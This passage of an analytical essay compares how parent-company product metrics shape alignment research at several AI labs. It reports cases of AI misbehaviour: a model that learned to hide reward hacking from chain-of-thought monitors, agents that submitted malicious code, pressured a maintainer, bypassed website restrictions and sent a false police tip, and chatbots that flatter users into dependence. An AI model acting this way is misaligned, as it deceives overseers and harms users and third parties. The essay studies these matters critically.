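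ByteDance judges some of its researchers differently from others. According to Geopolitechs, different Seed teams compete on the same problem, while work on the main Doubao models is organised by stage of training. Chinese media reported in January 2025 that the company had created a programme called Seed Edge for riskier research, with longer periods between assessments and its own supply of chips. This resembles the patient funding that Azoulay and colleagues studied in biology. Researchers outside the programme may have less time to show results, and ByteDance hasn't published the standards it uses for either group.

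The separation is weakest in the models themselves. Seed's main models power an app with more than 100 million daily users, so ByteDance can measure how a very large audience responds to any change in them. The company also has long experience of A/B testing and sells its testing software to other businesses. ByteDance could easily choose the version of Doubao that brings the most people back, but no public document shows that it does. Because it is privately owned, it publishes far less about its business than Alibaba does.

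ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, is a growing influence on Seed. The research firm IDC gave Volcano Engine 49.2% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025 and Alibaba 27%, according to Lu. Omdia, another research firm, put Alibaba first with 35.8%, according to Caixin. The two firms probably counted different services. Volcano Engine's business customers want reliable models, but ByteDance's main income still comes from people watching and shopping on its video apps. Consumer use probably influences Seed's main models more than cloud customers do, and Seed Edge is partly protected from that influence.

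### xAI and the seconds people spend with Grok

xAI started outside a consumer company and later acquired one. In March 2025 Elon Musk merged it with his social network X, saying that the two companies would combine their data, models, computing power and staff. Grok, xAI's chatbot, was already available inside X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite internet company, bought the combined business in February 2026.

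Grok's companion characters are a direct attempt to win users' attention. The first ones, released in July 2025, included Ani, an animated woman who flirts with users and has a score for her affection towards them. A higher score unlocks more intimate behaviour, which gives people a reason to keep talking. In a system prompt that became public, xAI instructed the character to behave as a jealous and codependent girlfriend.

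The Washington Post, citing people familiar with xAI, reported in February 2026 that Musk had promoted a metric called "user active seconds", the time people spent conversing with Grok. The same people described loosened limits on sexual material as part of an effort to make Grok more popular. The newspaper did not publish a document setting a target, so the metric's use as a reward in training is unconfirmed. Musk says Grok's purpose is to seek the truth as far as possible.

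The report is still the best evidence of a consumer metric at any of the five companies. It says that the head of the lab promoted a metric that measures time spent, not just the number of users. The companions are what one would expect from such a goal, but Musk also dislikes restrictions on speech and might have approved a flirtatious chatbot even if he wasn't trying to increase time spent.

X and xAI share technology as well. In January 2026 they published code for X's recommendation system, which uses a model architecture derived from Grok to predict whether a user will like, reply to, share or linger on a post. The system learns from engagement, as Meta's planned recommenders would. It is separate from the Grok chatbot, so the code doesn't show that the chatbot learned from engagement.

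SpaceX's income creates a different incentive, because Anthropic's large payments for computing don't depend on how many people use Grok. A finance department might prefer to rent out more chips and train fewer models. Renting is therefore the stronger influence on how SpaceX uses its chips, while consumer use appears to have had more influence on how Grok behaves.

| Company | Metric the parent stresses | How the research unit is separated | Best evidence of inheritance | Best evidence against | Stronger pull |
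|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Cloud revenue from outside customers; users of the Qwen app | Under the chief executive, in the same financial segment as the app | Customers got chips more easily than Qwen's staff; executives wanted models to serve the cloud and a "super AI app" | The daily-user target is a rumour; Alibaba moved a model lab out of its shopping business | Cloud revenue |
| Microsoft | Cloud growth; paid Copilot seats | Separate heads for models and Copilot since March 2026 | Models must improve Microsoft's products and reduce their cost | Research gets chips before cloud customers; Suleyman publicly rejected engagement as a goal | Cloud and other business revenue |
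| Amazon | Cloud revenue; retail sales | With chip design and quantum computing, apart from Alexa | Amazon judges Rufus by completed purchases | The lab moved under a cloud executive; Alexa+ can also use Claude | Cloud revenue |
| ByteDance | Use of its apps; advertising and shopping revenue | Seed and the Doubao app are in different departments; Seed Edge has longer assessments | Seed's main models power an app with more than 100 million daily users | Seed Edge reportedly has its own chips; no public document shows a user target for Seed | Consumer use |
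| xAI | Starlink and computing revenue at SpaceX; reportedly time spent with Grok | Little separation between the lab, Grok and X | The reported "user active seconds" measure; companions that reward continued conversation | No published document shows the measure in training; Musk's own views could explain the companions | Consumer use for Grok's behaviour, rental income for chips |

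## Do these firms do less alignment research, or a different kind?

A frontier unit that took on its parent's product metrics might cut its alignment research, or it might keep the researchers and move them to problems that customers notice, such as a chatbot that ignores instructions. In the second case the alignment budget would look the same, so outsiders need to know what the research is about as well as how much of it there is.

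Counting papers is the easiest way to measure a company's alignment research, but a company can stop its researchers from publishing. DeepMind's publication limits may make its research look smaller than it is, and a six-month delay can move a paper into the next year's count. Staff numbers would avoid this problem, but companies rarely give them. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, surveyed companies about their technical safety teams. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a headcount, which was more than ten. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research areas but not their sizes.

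Compute would be an even better measure, since a large team with no chips can't test much, but companies don't regularly report how much compute their alignment researchers get. Outside ratings combine many kinds of evidence, most of it from the companies themselves.

### Three counts of safety papers

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into nine approaches and asked which ones the companies had a reason to pursue. Three approaches looked likely to stay neglected: the study of model organisms (models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can examine the misbehaviour), the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and systems built to be safe from the start, for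 instance with formal proofs.

The forecast has not held up well for model organisms. By 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed them among the subjects that mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were teaching new safety researchers. Research with no apparent commercial use can evidently become popular inside companies within two years.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues looked at 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, found 1,178 on safety and reliability (about one in eight), and used these to compare Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities. The companies' research focused increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release, and less on problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in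 research on misinformation, healthcare, and persuasive and addictive features.

The gap on addictive features is the most relevant to product metrics. Consumer companies have the best data on what keeps people using a chatbot, and outsiders can't study it without their help. Strauss and colleagues therefore recommend giving outside researchers access to data from deployed systems. But the comparison included Anthropic and OpenAI, so it doesn't show that having a consumer parent caused the gap.

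The safety index has the most recent count, which runs to 31 May 2026. It covers research that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous abilities.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
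| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google DeepMind published the most alignment papers in 2023 but less than half as many as Anthropic in 2025. Its decline began after the merger with Google Brain and continued as it took over the Gemini app and tightened its publication rules, so it is reasonable to suspect product pressure. But OpenAI, which is not owned by a consumer technology company, published as many papers as Google DeepMind in 2025. Google DeepMind also sped up in 2026. At the pace of the first five months, it would publish about 17 papers that year, compared with Anthropic's 19. Some of the increase could come from papers that managers had held back in 2025.

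These numbers are small, and the selection may not be consistent, because Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracking site AI Lab Watch, chose the papers up to July 2025 and the institute's staff chose the later ones. Google DeepMind also publishes on many other subjects, including proteins and weather, so its 40 papers are probably a much smaller share of its research than Anthropic's 46 are of Anthropic's.

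Meta and xAI publish far less than the others, but so do DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which have no consumer parents and no papers in the institute's count. Ownership therefore can't be the only thing that determines how much safety research a company publishes. The count leaves out papers on hallucinations (false statements that models make confidently) and might also leave out a study of how chatbots affect lonely users. So it is a poor guide to whether a company studies the harms that its product metrics are most likely to cause.

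### What the safety grades measure

For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in July 2026. The institute gave them evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and let them decide how much weight to give each indicator. It then averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

| Company | Overall | Score | Current harms | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
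| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F | D+ |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans, monitoring and research for future systems that might escape human control. The two companies without a consumer parent scored highest in this category, as one would expect if consumer parents were bad for safety. But Google DeepMind scored much closer to OpenAI than to Meta, and DeepSeek and Mistral scored even lower than xAI. Governance grades partly reflect ownership directly, because the reviewers considered whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, while the institute lists Google DeepMind only as a for-profit company that is part of Google.

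Only two of the 37 indicators behind the grades concern research, one covering technical papers and the other support for outside researchers. The rest cover matters such as watermarks, whistleblowing and military use. A company also gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that does excellent alignment research could therefore lose marks for opposing such a ban.

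The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't always tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It also says its grades for current harms rely heavily on benchmarks and documented incidents, and probably understate problems such as self-harm and the loss of people's ability to think for themselves. These are harms one would expect from chasing engagement.

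Small gaps between companies don't mean much. If four reviewers graded each area and one of them marked Google a full letter lower in every area, Google's overall score would fall by 0.25, almost the whole gap between Google and OpenAI. The gap between Google and xAI is too large for one reviewer's grades to explain. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which didn't answer the 2026 survey.

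One of the index's main findings, reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Google said in the first version of its policy, in 2024, that it would pause further deployment or development. In the second version it said it might, and later versions contain no such commitment. Anthropic defended its retreat by arguing that strong precautions could be counterproductive if its competitors didn't take them too. Since companies with very different owners retreated in the same way, competition is a likelier cause than having a consumer technology parent.

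### Google DeepMind's programme

Google DeepMind has a fairly detailed plan for systems much more capable than today's. In an April 2025 technical report, its safety researchers considered AI at about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults and described four sources of severe harm: people misusing the AI, the AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend (misalignment), honest mistakes, and problems caused by interactions among many people and systems. They concentrated on the first two.

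DeepMind proposed two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers would first try to train the model to behave well, then add monitoring and security that should work even if the training had failed. Before a launch, the company would have to make a structured argument that the model was safe. It could argue that the model isn't capable of causing the harm (an inability case) or that the company would catch the model if it tried (a control case). DeepMind has made an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that it couldn't do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Inability cases become harder to make as models improve, so companies then have to rely more on control cases.

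Google's formal policy was slower to include misalignment. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four main risks: weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, and harmful manipulation. It describes the approach to misalignment as exploratory. An update in April 2026 set thresholds for models that can act stealthily or understand their own situation.

The manipulation tests seem to be the part of the programme most relevant to engagement, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists them under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. This suggests that Google is mainly worried about people using Gemini to manipulate others. A chatbot could pass a test designed for that and still flatter its own users into staying longer.

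In December 2025, the lab's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers measure progress by whether a method helps with a concrete task on a real model. The team said that newer models offered better ways to study dangerous behaviour, and that partial understanding had been useful before, for instance in getting models to reveal hidden goals. A sceptic could see the change as research drifting towards the product.

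Some of the team's later work is useful for both safety and products. In an informal update, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from its initial training and supervised fine-tuning, with later stages such as reinforcement learning contributing less. Yang and colleagues found much the same for sycophancy in open models. In one test, the DeepMind researchers gave the model a programming problem with a timing script it wasn't supposed to edit, and measured how often it cheated. In another, they had other models look for bad behaviour in Gemini's replies to 50,000 anonymised prompts from AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. They warned that many of the flagged cases were probably false alarms.

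Google DeepMind also funds safety research it doesn't control. The Future of Life Institute estimates that DeepMind's fund for outside researchers is $5 million to $15 million a year. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an independent alignment fund in February 2026. These sums are far smaller than the cost of training a frontier model, but the researchers who receive them don't have to help sell products.

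### Meta's programme

Meta started later and has published less. One of its two main safety teams works on preparedness, alignment and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and the other works on AI security. When asked whether it had a plan for keeping human-level AI controllable, Meta pointed to its safety framework, which it revised in April 2026. The institute still found no strategy for existential safety, though it did find evidence that Meta had begun to engage with the subject.

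The new framework includes loss of control as a risk for the first time and describes two ways it might happen. But it is weaker than the old one at the highest level of danger, where Meta used to tell its developers to stop and now lets them continue "with mitigations".

Meta also promises to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, followed by tests of whether it does. The description will cover honesty, following instructions and accepting shutdown. Honesty is the most interesting of these because Meta's earlier chatbot rules did not require the chatbots' statements to be true. If Meta publishes failures as well as successes, outsiders can check whether Muse models tell people things they don't want to hear.

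The gaps in the programme are hard to excuse in a social media company. According to the index, Meta did more testing than before but left out tests for manipulation. The institute also found no Meta grants or mentoring for outside safety researchers, although external testers got early access to versions of Muse Spark. Meta's three safety papers in the first five months of 2026 are up from one in all of 2025, but still fewer than half of Google DeepMind's.

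### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Google has published at least one unflattering result about its own training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning, often with another model's help, to catch misbehaviour. They look especially for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through an unintended shortcut, such as editing the test that checks a program instead of fixing the program.

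In October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's full report. Over the course of training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%.

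If the 26% rise means that the model hacked 126 times for every 100 times at the start, then silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought hacking was declining.

In a comparable run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacking at roughly the same rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning it in the other run. Similarly, if developers penalised a model for writing that a user wanted praise, it might learn to leave out that thought and still flatter the user, although Google's run didn't test this.

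Google deserves credit for publishing the figures, given that DeepMind's managers have blocked papers that made Gemini look bad. But Google risked fairly little by doing so, because the run was small and wasn't part of any production model, and its results support Google's existing policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

Labs that aren't owned by consumer technology companies have disclosed similar mistakes, some of them closer to their products. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least its second such incident. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had found a limited version of the problem in some released models, fixed it, and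 seen no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Complicated training systems seem to explain these mistakes better than product metrics do.

### Is alignment becoming product development?

Some critics think counting alignment papers is the wrong measure, because much of what companies call alignment is ordinary product work. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which has several co-authors at Google, quotes a complaint by Dai (2025) that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". If that is right, a company could double its alignment team without doing anything about long-term harm.

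Their own survey partly supports the complaint. They read 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences instead, typically a person's choice between two answers. A company that trains on such choices will make its chatbot more pleasing and can call it more aligned. If the woman with the café prefers the answer that calls her plan inspired, her choice counts as evidence of what she values, even though she would hate to lose her savings.

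This approach is probably less dominant than the survey suggests. Smart and colleagues began with four papers, most of them about training models on human feedback, and then searched the work that cited them. If they had begun with papers on interpretability or on catching deceptive models, they would have found a different body of work. Their argument about marketing is more persuasive. They report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method aligns them with values, a claim nobody had independently evaluated. Anthropic has no consumer parent company, so selling to institutions can evidently also make alignment work harder to distinguish from product work.

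The usual reply is that products need aligned models. People stop using an assistant that ignores their requests, so companies pay for research on how models interpret instructions, and some of that research should help align more capable systems. This argument has considerable merit, because the methods used to train chatbots to follow instructions came from alignment research, and a model that can't understand a request is unlikely to respect any limits the request sets.

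Wide use also reveals failures that laboratory testing misses, as Meta's trouble with Hindi speakers showed. A few hundred testers working office hours are unlikely to include many people who talk to a chatbot late at night for weeks. Since the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI has introduced tests for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. Older tests scored one reply to a fixed conversation, but in the newer ones the conversation changes with the model's replies, so they can detect a chatbot that starts well and gets worse.

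But when a company learns about harms from wide use, some people suffer them before anybody studies them. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots contributed to, and such lawsuits give a company a strong reason, unrelated to return visits, to improve its tests. A company can use its chat logs to study harms or to make a chatbot harder to leave, so whether wide use helps alignment depends on what the company looks for in the data.

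### Which problems would a product metric pay to solve?

Both arguments are easier to judge one problem at a time. Jha and colleagues distinguish between harms caused by a system's incompetence and harms caused by a competent system doing the wrong thing. Product metrics mostly give firms a reason to fix the first kind.

Training models to follow instructions is the clearest example of alignment work that also serves product metrics. A user who asks for a table of her monthly costs and gets an essay notices at once and may try another chatbot, so even a company that cared only about daily users would pay to fix this. The work is therefore product development, as the critics say, and it also makes models better aligned with their users, as the defenders say. But it isn't evidence that a company would fund alignment work that its metrics gave it no reason to fund.

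Refusing harmful requests is a mixed case. A refusal usually disappoints the person who asked and may end the session, so a company that cared only about engagement would want fewer refusals. It would also want to fix unnecessary ones, such as refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. The reasons to refuse dangerous requests are mainly the law, advertisers and the fear of scandal, which don't restrain every company equally. Google and Meta, for example, have more advertisers to lose than xAI, which makes Grok. Reviewers for the safety index cited reports that people had used Grok, whose limits had reportedly been loosened, to make sexual images of minors.

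A product metric would give a company a reason to keep flattery that users enjoy. Removing it makes the product feel worse, at least for a while, to the users whose behaviour the company measures. One reviewer for the index argued that psychosis and suicide linked to chatbots are cases where alignment is arguably working "too well", because the model gives people what they seem to want. That is a fair criticism of alignment to preferences, though it wouldn't apply to a model trained to serve users' longer-term interests. It also fits the gap that Strauss and colleagues found on persuasive and addictive features. Companies may be studying these features privately and know more than their papers show, but users would benefit only if the companies acted on what they learned.

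Deception that users never notice doesn't affect the metric. If an agent says it has checked forty invoices when it has checked thirty, and the other ten happen to be correct, the customer is satisfied and renews the subscription. A business that audits its agents will eventually catch some of this, so demand from business customers should encourage more research on it than demand from consumers does. Google's penalty run shows that this demand isn't enough, because a company that rewards models for appearing not to cheat may get models that are better at hiding it. Customer complaints could fall as a result.

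Risks from future systems are the least connected to product metrics, because no current user can complain about them. Fixing a current product can even make these risks worse. Jha and colleagues point out that reducing hallucinations serves people who worry about misinformation, but researchers who worry about AI taking control may object because it also makes the system more competent. A misaligned model could likewise use greater awareness of its own situation to evade its overseers.

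Google DeepMind nevertheless does a good deal of this research, which is the strongest evidence in this area that a consumer parent company doesn't have to displace it. Google must have reasons other than user numbers to fund it. DeepMind's leaders may believe the risks are real, and many of the researchers it wants to keep certainly do. The law may be another reason. California requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and Google and Meta both revised theirs in April 2026 as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. But a duty to publish a framework doesn't require a company to fund research, so Meta's papers over the next few years will be better evidence of its interest in the subject than its framework is.

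## Do labs without a consumer parent do any better?

If Google's and Meta's labs chase users because of who owns them, labs with no such owner should do it less. If they do it just as much, ownership isn't the main cause, and separating a lab from its parent wouldn't solve the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious comparison because neither belongs to a consumer company. But OpenAI runs the most widely used chatbot, while Anthropic makes most of its money from businesses and software developers.

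### OpenAI's own consumer business

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 as a research preview, and it soon became a mass-market product. The share of messages about work fell from about half in June 2024 to about 27% in July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Work messages more than tripled in that time, but personal ones grew about eightfold.

OpenAI hoped ChatGPT would reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. According to IT之家's *消息称OpenAI ChatGPT周活用户即将破10亿，但较预期晚了半年* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, it was still just short of that in late July 2026, seven months after the target date. The article attributes the delay to rival chatbots and the poor reception of GPT-5.

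The New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries described a goal more closely connected to how the chatbot talks than the target of a billion weekly users is. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to employees with access to the company's internal messages. His announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Nobody has published anything as specific about Google's targets for its Gemini team.

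OpenAI says it doesn't aim for time spent. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and announces reminders to take a break during long sessions. But the company still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. If the woman with the café spent five minutes every evening with a chatbot that flattered her, she would count as a loyal daily user, and her short sessions would look healthy.

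The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the Times investigation found that OpenAI optimised the chatbot to increase interaction. This goes further than OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o episode. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Among hundreds of millions of users, some crises would happen however the chatbot behaved, so the count can't show how many its flattery caused.

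Advertising gives OpenAI another reason to want users to return. Sam Altman called advertising a last resort in 2024, according to Olson's *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (2026), but the company announced ads in January 2026. It had burned through about $8 billion the year before. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, defended the decision in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026), arguing that OpenAI's mission was to benefit everyone, not only people who can pay.

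PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* quotes a promise from Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Even if OpenAI keeps that promise, it would still gain from longer conversations, which have room for more advertisements.

OpenAI has sometimes put competition ahead of revenue. In December 2025 it declared a "code red" and delayed advertising to focus its resources on improving ChatGPT. A year later it needed revenue more. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations. OpenAI also expected to burn $45 billion of cash that year. It told Fortune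 that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, so it may come to depend less on consumers.

### What OpenAI's researchers have complained about

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that by that August nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

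These complaints are more than two years old and were made before OpenAI had sold any advertisements. More recent complaints concern research in general. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times story carried by the Irish Times, cites ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 to try research he said was "hard to do at OpenAI".

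According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT focus triggers exit of senior-level employees*, teams working on image generation, video generation and agents also had trouble getting compute. OpenAI seems to have favoured its main language models over nearly everything else, including other consumer products such as image and video generators. The company's leaders replied that foundational research remained central, and one research executive argued that combining it with real products speeds up both.

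Andrea Vallone's departure was the most relevant to alignment. TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026) reports that she had led safety research on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and that she went to Anthropic. The Financial Times counted her among those who left over the change in strategy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who also left, complained of a tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company, which concerns OpenAI's reputation more than its user numbers.

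OpenAI has therefore done much of what critics fear from Google and Meta, without a parent company telling it to.

### Anthropic's customers pay for finished work

Anthropic has never sold an advertisement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based sales, in which customers pay for the amount of work the models do. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous year.

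Anthropic argued in *Claude is a space to think* that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to increase the time people spend with Claude and how often they return. In its example, someone mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising can ask about stress or habits, while one with advertising also has a reason to look for something to sell. The argument is sound, but it was easy for Anthropic to make because a company with so few consumers gives up little by refusing to advertise to them. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, the research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. Anthropic has also said only that it would explain its reasons if it changed its mind about advertising.

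Anthropic's own commercial pressures favor coding and agents. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people at large companies who use Claude for anything other than programming bring in less than $75 a month on average. So a research project that improves Claude's programming is likely to be worth much more to Anthropic than one that makes Claude more pleasant to talk to.

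Anthropic bills by usage, so it earns more when an agent takes a longer route, yet it says its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with the previous version. Work that used to cost a customer $100 now costs $60, so Anthropic has to sell about 67% more of it to earn the same amount. It presumably accepts this because businesses read their bills and can switch to a rival, whereas a lonely person talking to a chatbot gets no similar bill for the time.

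The filing also describes a plan that may matter more for alignment than chat or coding. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the company closely, interprets the plan as a bet on AI that improves AI, which Anthropic believes it must achieve or lose to its rivals. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If this interpretation of the plan is right, competition is the strongest pressure on Anthropic's agenda, as it seems to be for Google's work on self-improving AI.

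### Public shareholders and consumer partners

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and by 4 December they were trading 45% above the offer price. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Public shareholders have little power, because the founders hold a bare majority in most votes and a separate trust elects most of the board. But a researcher with savings in company stock still has a personal reason to care about next quarter's revenue, because it can affect the share price, even if no manager has given her a target.

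Anthropic is also under financial pressure, because it will need much more usage to cover its computing commitments. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) cites $637 billion of these commitments, more than nine years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic has to pay for the chips whether or not anyone uses them, while many customers can leave at short notice.

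Anthropic has no consumer parent, but it still depends on consumer companies. Google and Amazon own stakes in it and supply much of its compute, and nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The filing describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners, which limits their formal control. They could still influence Anthropic as suppliers, but as cloud companies they would want businesses to run more work on Claude and have little to gain from longer chats.

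### When an agent finishes the job by the wrong means

Anthropic's models have failed in ways that should worry a company selling agents. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. In replays, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce the attacks. The institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Newer Claude models attacked less often, though their output more often mentioned being tested. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

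Anthropic disclosed other cases from its own evaluations and internal work in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by getting around a restriction when it should have stopped. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam and called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company's share prospectus also disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests.

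These failures deserve as much weight as OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o. They are also what one might expect from a business that charges for completed tasks. Training that rewards an agent for finishing could teach it to treat a login screen or a rule as one more obstacle, much as training on thumbs-up clicks can teach a chatbot to flatter. But this explanation is a guess, because Anthropic hasn't shown which rewards produced the behaviour, and every lab now trains agents, including those funded by advertising.

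### Character.AI

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. It trained its own language models and let people talk to invented characters. In 2023 the company said active users spent more than two hours a day on it. It had investors but no parent company, and its product was conversation, so it had a strong reason to pursue engagement from the start.

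In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked for months with one of its characters. The company contested the claims and said it had added safety measures. In late 2025 it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case. Google was a defendant partly because in 2024 it had paid to license the start-up's technology and rehired the founders.

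Character.AI is a useful example because it had no consumer parent to shape its design. It is weaker evidence about frontier labs, since it was small and largely stopped training its own large models after the Google deal.

### What researchers' moves can show

Moves by people who know these labs well are weak evidence about how the labs differ. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, a total of 39% to labs without a consumer parent. Another 21% went to Meta, and they were probably not trying to escape product metrics.

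Zeki also compared arrivals with departures. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7, Meta 3 and DeepMind about 2. Faster growth explains some of the difference. Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 10. One hires 162 and grows by 152%, Anthropic's average annual rate, and the other hires 37 and grows by 27%, DeepMind's rate. Their ratios of hires to departures are about 16 and 4, even though they retain people equally well.

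Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left because of large cash offers, shares in rivals about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the race. One former engineer blamed product work, saying that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then had to build things for Google. Google's agreement with the US military may have pushed others out, but Nolan's sources did not mention it. The figures don't separate alignment researchers from other staff.

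Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, gave a reason more directly related to ownership. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes him as saying that his new company might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". He contrasted this with Google, which is a public company. Anthropic is now public too, though it has the same public-benefit form as Dean's start-up. Its prospectus warns that employees who think it has abandoned its values may leave. That risk could protect alignment research, but only while enough of the people Anthropic needs care about such research.

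### The case for a rich parent

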